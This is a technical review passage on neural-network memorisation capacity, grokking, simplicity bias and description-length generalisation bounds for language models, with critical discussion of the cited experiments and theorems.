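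For models trained at 16-bit precision, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight and ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Training at 32 bits doubled the storage size of the weights but raised the average only to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most. With the two largest datasets, one model had not reached its capacity when training stopped.

If 3.6 bits per weight also holds for much larger models, an 8-billion-weight model can store about 29 billion bits, far more than one would infer from the estimated LLCs of language models. That is less than 0.002 bits per token for a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Such a model cannot have memorised most of its training text, although a text that recurs thousands of times, such as a software licence, can take up much more than an average share of the storage capacity.

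On web text, unintended memorisation rose and then fell as the dataset grew. The loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation.

The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Part of the fall in memorisation follows from how unintended memorisation is defined. The reference model was larger and had seen more text. Once the smaller model predicts a text worse than the reference model does, its unintended memorisation of that text counts as zero, even if it has stored some details.

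Reproducing a training text word for word does not prove that a model memorised it. When the dataset was large and free of duplicates, models given the first 32 tokens of a text completed it about as often for texts they had never seen as for training texts.

### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described a delayed change from memorisation to generalisation, which they called grokking. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. The networks soon answered every training equation correctly but still failed on equations left out of training. Many training steps later, they suddenly learned to answer those too.

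The addition table modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Memorising the answers to a fifth of them takes about 17,400 bits, but the rule that produces them is a short formula. A network that switches from memorising to using the rule could therefore need far fewer bits in its weights.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, looked for this change by compressing networks throughout training. Ordinary file compression misses it because random digits left over from initialisation and training dominate the file. They therefore simplified the weights first, a step called coarse-graining:

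1. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest patterns. A matrix of 128 by 512 weights has 65,536 numbers, but an approximation with 10 patterns needs only about 6,400.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Reject the result if the loss has changed by more than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, compress it with the program bzip2.

A search over the number of patterns and the grid spacing finds the smallest acceptable file. The size of this file is an upper bound on the complexity of the simplified network. It was 30 to 40 times smaller than the size obtained without coarse-graining.

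On all four arithmetic operations tested, the networks' complexity rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (any method that discourages complicated solutions) stayed complex and never generalised. This rise and fall is in the complexity of the weights, unlike the fitting and compression phases of the information plane, which concern the hidden layers.

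The main result needs some caution because the regularised networks were trained to have a property that lowers their measured complexity. Besides weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, DeMoss and colleagues added noise and a penalty on spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over different patterns. The penalty favours matrices with few strong patterns, which compress well in the first step. When the researchers used rounding alone, the rise and fall did not appear in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction.

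DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity drives grokking. Their experiments show that complexity and test accuracy change together, and that regularisation affects both. The experiments do not separate the effect of lower complexity from other effects of regularisation.

### Does simplification cause generalisation?

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested the cause more directly. They measured effective rank, the number of equally strong patterns that would have the same spectral entropy as the matrix. The 29 transformers that grokked all memorised the training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

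In one of the main weight matrices, effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. The fall usually began earlier, but in 28 of the 29 runs it began only after test accuracy had passed 10%. In seven networks that memorised without generalising, effective rank fell by only 15% to 23%, compared with about 60% in the networks that generalised.

If low rank caused generalisation, imposing it from the start should make grokking happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix by writing it as the product of two narrower ones. This factorisation changes training even without a limit on rank, so the control used the same factorisation at full rank. The table shows how many of five runs grokked and the average step at which those runs grokked.

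| Highest rank allowed | Limit on an internal matrix | Limit on the token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 runs, step 14,100 | 5 runs, step 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 runs, step 14,350 | 1 run, step 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 runs, step 16,312 | 4 runs, step 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 runs, step 16,417 | none |
| 8 | 1 run, step 12,500 | none |

The lower averages in some rows exclude failed runs, so they do not show that the limit helped. The control also mattered, because in a simpler network, writing the matrix as a product made grokking seven to eight times faster even at full rank. Comparing the limited networks with an ordinary one would have made this speedup look like an effect of low rank.

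Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their results are good evidence against the idea that low rank alone speeds up generalisation in these networks. However, rank does not determine description length, because a 128 by 512 weight matrix with rank 16 still takes 10,240 numbers to specify, and those numbers can be precise or coarse. Limiting rank may also make a solution harder to find even when the solution fits within the limit.

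*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes an experiment that controlled the size of the weights to separate their growth from a collapse in spectral entropy, and identifies the collapse as the immediate cause of the delay ending. The causal question therefore remains open.

The timing also depends on the network and on how one defines the end of compression. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that effective rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after generalisation. In a simple network, effective rank at the transition to generalisation was three to five times its final value. In a transformer, 87% of the fall was complete by the transition without layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, but only 25% was complete with it. Measuring only at grokking can thus make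 the final solution look much more complex than it is.

### The size of the weights

An older explanation of grokking uses the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates it with a model that has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and the weights start at −1 and 1. Training first raises both by the same amount, to about 0 and 2. This fits the example, but the model would output 8 for 3 + 4. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line where they add up to 2, until both are close to 1, where the norm is smallest. The model now outputs 7 for 3 + 4.

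The training example fits both addition and the rule "double the second number". Weight decay helps here only because addition happens to have the smaller weight norm. If doubling had been the correct rule, weight decay would have moved the model away from it.

In larger networks, the evidence linking weight norm to grokking is mixed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similar average weight sizes at the moment of grokking in five networks of the same width. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two, and earlier grokking where the norm fell faster. But the networks in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) grokked without weight decay while their norms grew, so grokking does not require a falling norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model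 Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with penalties other than weight decay, including one that favours low-rank matrices.

The weight norm is also a poor substitute for description length because, as DeMoss and colleagues point out, small weights can still store information in their later digits. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that other measures of complexity fall as generalisation improves, but presents this link as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof about how training works.

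### Capacity and the speed of learning

Modular arithmetic can also be used to test whether networks generalise because they run out of capacity to memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on random answers. They found about 0.785 bits per weight, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. The two experiments differed in architecture, data and training, so bits per weight is not a fixed property of transformers.

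For division modulo 97, memorising half of the table takes about 30,900 bits, which by this estimate requires about 39,000 weights. Song and Ye found that networks somewhat larger than memorisation requires still generalised without delay, and only considerably larger ones grokked. This suggests that lack of capacity is not the only reason networks generalise, since otherwise networks with room to memorise would do so first.

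Song and Ye attribute this to speed. According to the curve they fitted, memorising random answers took about 37 epochs when the data filled a tenth of a network's capacity, and about 3,100 when they filled half. A network with little spare capacity can therefore find the rule before it has finished memorising, while a larger one memorises first. For each of ten prime moduli, they found the network size at which memorising and finding the rule took equally long. These sizes ranked the moduli in almost the same order as the sizes at which grokking was observed to start (a rank correlation of 0.988), but were typically about 48% larger.

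This relation is also a correlation, and the time to generalise may include some memorisation. Still, networks with spare capacity generalise immediately, which shows that networks can generalise without filling their memory.

### When a feature is worth its bits

Networks often use a simple feature of the data even when a more complicated one predicts better, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Marty and colleagues explain it with a two-part code, in which describing the predictor takes a fixed number of bits and encoding the data takes more bits with every example.

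Suppose a complicated rule takes 500 more bits to state than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example. With 2,000 examples it saves only 200 bits, so the simple rule gives the shorter total. The totals are equal at 5,000 examples. With 20,000, the complicated rule saves 2,000 bits and shortens the total by 1,500.

The same reasoning applies to memorisation. Storing an answer modulo 113 takes 6.8 bits, so if a network needs 5,000 bits to encode the rule, memorising takes fewer bits for up to about 730 equations. This calculation depends on the number of examples, not training steps, so it can explain why the rule is the better solution in grokking, but not why a network takes thousands of steps to find it.

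Marty and colleagues tested the account on the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit in an image was 5 or higher. They estimated how hard each feature was to learn by shuffling all the others, so that only that feature was informative, and measuring the area between a network's learning curve and its final loss, as in EDL. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and checked which feature each network relied on by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images and measuring the drop in accuracy.

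In the first experiment, the digit's colour matched the answer in 75% of images and its shape matched in all of them. Predicting from colour requires 0.81 bits per image, while a perfect shape detector requires almost none but takes longer to learn. As predicted, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

In the second experiment, shape gave the right answer in only 85% of images, so a network relying on shape alone would have a loss of 0.61 bits per image. The images belonged to two equally common groups in which the colours had opposite meanings, and a pattern of pixels along one edge revealed the group. Neither colour nor pattern alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it, an example of synergy. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, but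 with more data they switched to using the patterns with colour. These networks would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns, even though their loss had improved on images like the training data.

The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all versions of the task. Noisier colours made networks abandon colour sooner, and a larger set of patterns delayed the switch to them. One figure caption reverses the second effect, contradicting the paper's text and theory. Because Marty and colleagues changed the data themselves, the experiments show that the amount of data and the complexity of a feature affect which features a network uses.

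The experiments are weaker evidence that compression is the mechanism. A feature's estimated description length measures how many examples a similar network needs to learn it, so some agreement with the theory is expected even if compression is not the mechanism. The networks also changed gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate predictors uses different features. All the networks had two hidden layers and processed small images.

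If the account holds more widely, a network can have too much training data as well as too little. Too few examples favour the simple shortcut, and too many can make a complicated but unreliable feature worth learning. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining helps because it reduces the number of bits needed to describe useful features. If it reduced the extra bits needed for the complicated rule from 500 to 100, the rule would make up for them after 1,000 examples instead of 5,000. They did not test this, since all their networks started from random weights.

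## Description length and generalisation

A short description of a trained network can guarantee that its generalisation gap is small, provided the code used to describe the network was chosen before seeing the training data. This guarantee is often called the Occam bound and has a short proof.

### The Occam bound

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before collecting any data. Its error rate on n independent examples is then a sample average, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average is lower than the true error rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For 50,000 examples and t = 0.01, the bound is about 1 in 22,000.

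The inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training selected that network for doing well on those same examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give a proof that solves this by covering every network that training could have produced. It uses a prefix code, in which network h takes L(h) bits. Each network gets its own margin t(h), just wide enough that its training error is misleading by more than t(h) with a probability of at most δ × 2^(−L(h)). The probability that this happens for any network is at most the sum of these terms. By the Kraft inequality, that sum is no more than δ. Solving for the margin shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

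generalisation gap ≤ √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network with a description of 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.26. At 100,000 bits, the bound rises to 0.83. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the bound is 14.9, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

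The code must be fixed before training because a code chosen afterwards can give any network a short code word. For example, it could give the trained network a one-bit code word. The formula would then put the gap below 0.7 percentage points, even if the network had only memorised its training set.

PAC-Bayes bounds are the version for noisy weights. They replace L with the net cost from the bits-back argument, KL(Q‖P), where P is the prior and Q the distribution after training. In one common form, the average gap of networks drawn from Q is at most

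√( (KL(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

If a million weights take 0.6 bits each, the figure for the wider of the two bell curves in the earlier example, the limit is 2.0, which is still vacuous. The limit drops to 0.26 only if the average falls to 0.01 bits per weight, so training can have made hardly any weights more precise than they were under P.

### Random labels

Classical learning theory derives its guarantees from the whole class of models that a method can choose from. The guarantee is stronger when the class is less able to fit arbitrary labels (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested how well ordinary image networks can fit such labels by training the same networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with a random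 label for every photograph. The table shows results without weight decay or random cropping of the images.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
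| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly with the same training settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fit labels to images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights.

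The two networks had the same architecture and training method, but only one generalised. A measure that depends only on the architecture or the training method therefore cannot explain the difference. The Occam bound could still explain it, because L can differ between two networks of the same design.

A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain nearly all of their 166,000 bits. The bound is then 1.07, which correctly gives no guarantee, since the gap cannot exceed 1. The true labels are much more compressible. Blier and Ollivier's best prequential code for them took 34,600 bits, and a description of that length would limit the gap to 0.49. However, the Occam bound only limits the error on new photographs if the code can be decoded without the training photographs, and the prequential code cannot be.

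### Guarantees for language models

Lotfi and colleagues had to deal with two further problems to apply the Occam bound to language models. First, tokens in a text depend on each other, so the 2023 paper treats whole documents as the independent examples. Second, Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, but next-token loss has no upper limit. They therefore mixed the model's prediction with a small share of a uniform distribution. With a share of 1% and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, no token's loss can exceed about 22 bits, and the mixing increases it by at most 0.015 bits.

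The weights also had to be extremely compressible. The researchers started from random weights, which a seed can specify, and allowed training to change them only through a list of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers. They rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 levels. The longest list then takes at most about 100 kilobytes, compared with 500 megabytes for all 124 million weights of the smallest GPT-2 model at 32 bits each.

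The best guaranteed loss for this model was 12.12 bits per token, below the 15.62 of random guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but the compressed model performed poorly. Its loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained model, and it often generated ungrammatical text. The bound for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits per token.

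When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became weaker, as expected if they depend on learnable structure. The paper also reports that larger models generalise better. For models with up to 849 million weights, the guaranteed losses were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, and the best was only 0.17 bits lower than the smallest model's. The researchers tuned the smallest model most thoroughly, so better tuning might have improved the larger models further.

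More data would permit longer descriptions. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a bound that counts every token as a data point, even though tokens depend on each other. With billions or trillions of data points, rounding the weights of existing models after normal training shortened their descriptions enough.

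| Model | Compression | Data points | Guaranteed bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | short list of numbers | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | rounding | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

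The LLaMA2 bounds use a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The largest model has the weakest guarantee of the three because its description is the longest. At 2 bits per weight, its 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits. If the loss can vary by 20 bits, the square-root term adds about 4.0 bits to the guaranteed loss, compared with 1.3 for the 7-billion-weight model. The bound therefore cannot explain why larger models predict better.

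Simple word statistics cannot account for these guarantees. Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same bound for Markov chains. The best chain had a guaranteed loss of 10.5 bits, and chains with longer memory did much worse because they had to store many more statistics.

Researchers also trained GPT-2 models either on number sequences generated by short formulas or on random sequences of the same numbers, then compressed the models by rounding their weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences far sooner than the formula-generated ones. This fits the idea that rules take fewer bits to store than memorised data.

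The guarantee for tokens covers less than the one for documents. It concerns the average loss if every context in the text stayed the same and only the next token were drawn again, so it does not cover new contexts. After the first half of a software licence, for example, a new draw would nearly always give the same next word, so a model that had only memorised the licence would also do well. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many different continuations. They also approximated the quantity that the bound limits and found correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% between it and the performance of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks.

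### Bounds and model size

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the bound for tokens. When the loss varies little from token to token, the bound's largest term is proportional to the description length per token, C, instead of its square root. In their example, a model is trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed compute budget, and rounded to 3 bits per weight. C is then about 1/9, so the term is a third of the size it would be with the square root. The bound limits the generalisation gap to about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token. With a training loss of around 2 nats, the loss is therefore at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 nats for random guessing.

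The researchers evaluated the bound for Pythia models quantised to 4 bits per weight. The guaranteed loss fell as models grew, but the largest term in the generalisation gap did not shrink, because the ratio of weights to tokens stayed the same. The gap narrowed because two smaller terms shrank, the variation in loss and the degradation from quantisation. They left out the 12-billion-weight model because it did not quantise properly.

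To find a stronger effect of size, the paper uses regret, the prequential code length minus the code length under the final model. In the Pythia models, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so the regret per token fell. Over the tested range, regret still gave weaker bounds than counting 4 bits per weight. The paper predicts that regret will give the shorter description at around 20 billion weights, though a figure caption gives 30 billion.

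Bounds that use regret in this way are not strict guarantees. Like the simpler estimate of epiplexity, regret subtracts one upper limit from another.

### The theorem on regret

Yang and colleagues aim to give regret a firmer basis. Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels and W the final weights. They prove that, under one condition,

expected regret ≥ I(Y; W | X).

The right-hand side is the information the weights provide about the labels to someone who already has the inputs. If training is deterministic, it is also the average length of the best code for the weights, given the inputs. If training is random, the bits-back argument gives the same quantity, because the receiver can recover the random choices.

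The proof starts with the regret, which is the logarithm of the labels' probability under the final network divided by their probability under the prequential code. The condition is that the final network gives the labels at least as high a probability as they have given only the inputs and the final weights. Replacing the numerator with this second probability therefore cannot increase the ratio. Bayes' rule then splits the logarithm into the information between weights and labels and a second term, whose average is a KL divergence and so cannot be negative.

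Yang and colleagues argue that the condition typically holds because many sets of labels lead to the same weights, so the weights leave the labels uncertain. It fails if the network underfits or memorises strongly. They could not check the condition directly because nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights.

The condition may not usually hold. Changing one label changes some of the training updates, and at ordinary numerical precision the final weights will probably differ at least slightly. If so, the weights identify the labels exactly, and the condition holds only if the network gives the training labels a probability of exactly 1.

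The description length in the theorem can also be zero for a network that has learned a lot. If every photograph has only one possible label, the inputs already determine the labels, so the weights cannot add any information about them. With 1,000 random labels from ten classes, the description length can be as high as 3,322 bits. It is therefore a much narrower measure than the number of bits needed to write down a network for someone who doesn't know the correct labels.

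This also weakens the connection with the information bottleneck. The full description length of the weights limits how much the encoder depends on the training set, but the theorem on regret treats the inputs as known. Regret therefore does not necessarily limit how much information the weights contain about those inputs.

### A bound that allows every error

Yang and colleagues get from regret to generalisation using the PAC-MDL bound, which Avrim Blum and John Langford published in 2003. The bound applies to a pool of *m* + *n* labelled examples, split at random into *m* for training and *n* for testing. Suppose a network makes *a* errors on the training examples. The bound allows *b* errors on the test examples if the probability that a random split would put at least *b* of the *a* + *b* errors in the test set is no lower than a threshold. A longer description of the network lowers the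 threshold and so allows more errors.

The code for the network has to be fixed before the split, but the code in the theorem on regret depends on the training inputs. Yang and colleagues therefore include the split itself in the description. If C(m+n, m) is the number of possible splits and R the expected regret, their threshold for training without randomness is

(δ/2) × 2^(−2R/δ) / C(m+n, m).

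The factor 2/δ appears because the theorem concerns the average regret over many training sets, while the bound has to hold for a single training set. With δ = 0.05, the factor multiplies the regret by 40.

A calculation not in the paper suggests that this bound is always vacuous. Suppose the network makes no errors in training and gets every test example wrong. Only one split puts all n errors in the test set, so the probability of that split is 1/C(m+n, m). The threshold is always lower than that, even if the regret is zero, so the bound allows every test example to be wrong.

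With 4 training examples and 2 test examples, there are 15 possible splits. If there are two errors in total, the probability that both fall in the test set is 1/15, or 0.067, while the threshold for δ = 0.05 is at most 0.0017. Training errors do not bring the probability below the threshold. When every test example is an error (b = n), the probability with a training errors is C(n+a, a) times the probability with none, and the threshold is the same.

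The cause is the number of bits needed to describe the split between training and test examples. A description that identifies the training examples could also describe a classifier that is right on exactly those examples and wrong on all the others. For 15,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, describing the split alone takes about 24,300 bits.

The second bound, for training with randomness, has the same problem. It limits the KL divergence between the training error rate and the error rate in the whole pool. For these numbers of photographs, the term for the split alone allows a divergence of 1.12 nats. A network that made no training errors but got every test photograph wrong would reach only 0.51 nats. Regret may still be related to generalisation, but these two bounds do not establish that it is.

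### Correlations between regret and the gap

Yang and colleagues also tested the relation directly. They trained 540 networks of three depths on samples of 15,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, varying the batch size and the strength of weight decay. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret had a correlation of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.88 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate.

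The estimates from Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound did less well. The sum of the bound's two terms had a correlation of 0.72 with the gap in error rate, and the information that the weights contain about the training set had a correlation of only 0.08. Yang and colleagues took these numbers from the earlier study instead of recalculating them on their own networks, which they had trained in blocks.

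They trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and report correlations of 0.9 or higher. Three networks had negative regret because they had barely learned the training data. Of the 99 networks, 87 had the same architecture and differed only in weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or the training run. The results therefore mostly show that regret and the gap respond similarly to stronger regularisation.

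Some of the correlation follows from the definition of regret. The prequential code adds up losses on blocks of data that the network has not yet trained on, so each block serves as a small test set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last block contained about 12% of the photographs, and the network that encoded it had trained on the other 88%. Regret and the gap in loss are also both calculated by subtracting the final training loss. The gap is in fact a term in regret, which equals n times the gap plus the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues introduced.

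Yang and colleagues do not report two controls that could show whether regret adds anything to an ordinary test. The first would predict the generalisation gap using only the loss on the last block minus the final training loss. If this worked as well as the full regret, the earlier code lengths would be unnecessary. The second would correlate the gap with excess description length, which leaves out the part of regret that is the gap itself. Regret may still be useful in practice because it needs no separate test set, although it requires training in stages.

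### Whether compression causes generalisation

Many explanations of why networks generalise appeal to Occam's razor. Training supposedly prefers the simplest network that fits the data, and simple networks supposedly generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation. The classical theorems are about the simplicity of a class of models. In their view, calling a property of one network "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

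The Occam bound in effect also concerns a class of networks, even though L is the code length of a single network. The guarantee holds because few networks can have short code words, at most 2^L with L bits. L depends on the code, and the proof works for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives its shortest code words to networks most people would call complicated. Choosing a code that gives short code words to good networks requires an assumption about the data.

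Although a short description guarantees a small generalisation gap, the gap can also be small when the description is long. A normally trained GPT-2 model predicts new text far better than the compressed version, even though only the compressed version has a non-vacuous guarantee when documents are the data points. A bound for a compressed network therefore doesn't show that the original network generalises because it is compressible.

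Experiments that change the networks give mixed evidence. Limiting the rank of weight matrices did not speed up grokking. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay changed test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 percentage points, whereas the architecture changed it by more than 30. If a preference for simple solutions matters, much of it probably comes from the architecture and the way gradient descent searches, rather than from an explicit penalty.

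Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. When they gave networks random weights, they found a strong bias towards functions with short descriptions. About 2^K functions have a description of K bits, so if all functions were equally likely, almost every function that fits the training data would be complicated. A bias that halves a function's probability for each additional bit cancels the growth in the number of functions.

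This bias also provides a code for the Occam bound, since a function that random weights produce with probability p can have a code word of about −log₂ p bits. The code doesn't depend on the training data, but the probabilities are very hard to estimate for large networks.

Mingard and colleagues also varied the strength of the bias by moving networks between an ordered and a chaotic regime. In simple true-or-false classification tasks, the bias and how well each function fit the data together predicted which functions trained networks would learn. Because the researchers varied the bias itself, this is better evidence for a causal role than a correlation across trained networks would be.

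But the same bias can help only if the data have a simple pattern. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on randomly labelled photographs did no better than guessing on new ones.
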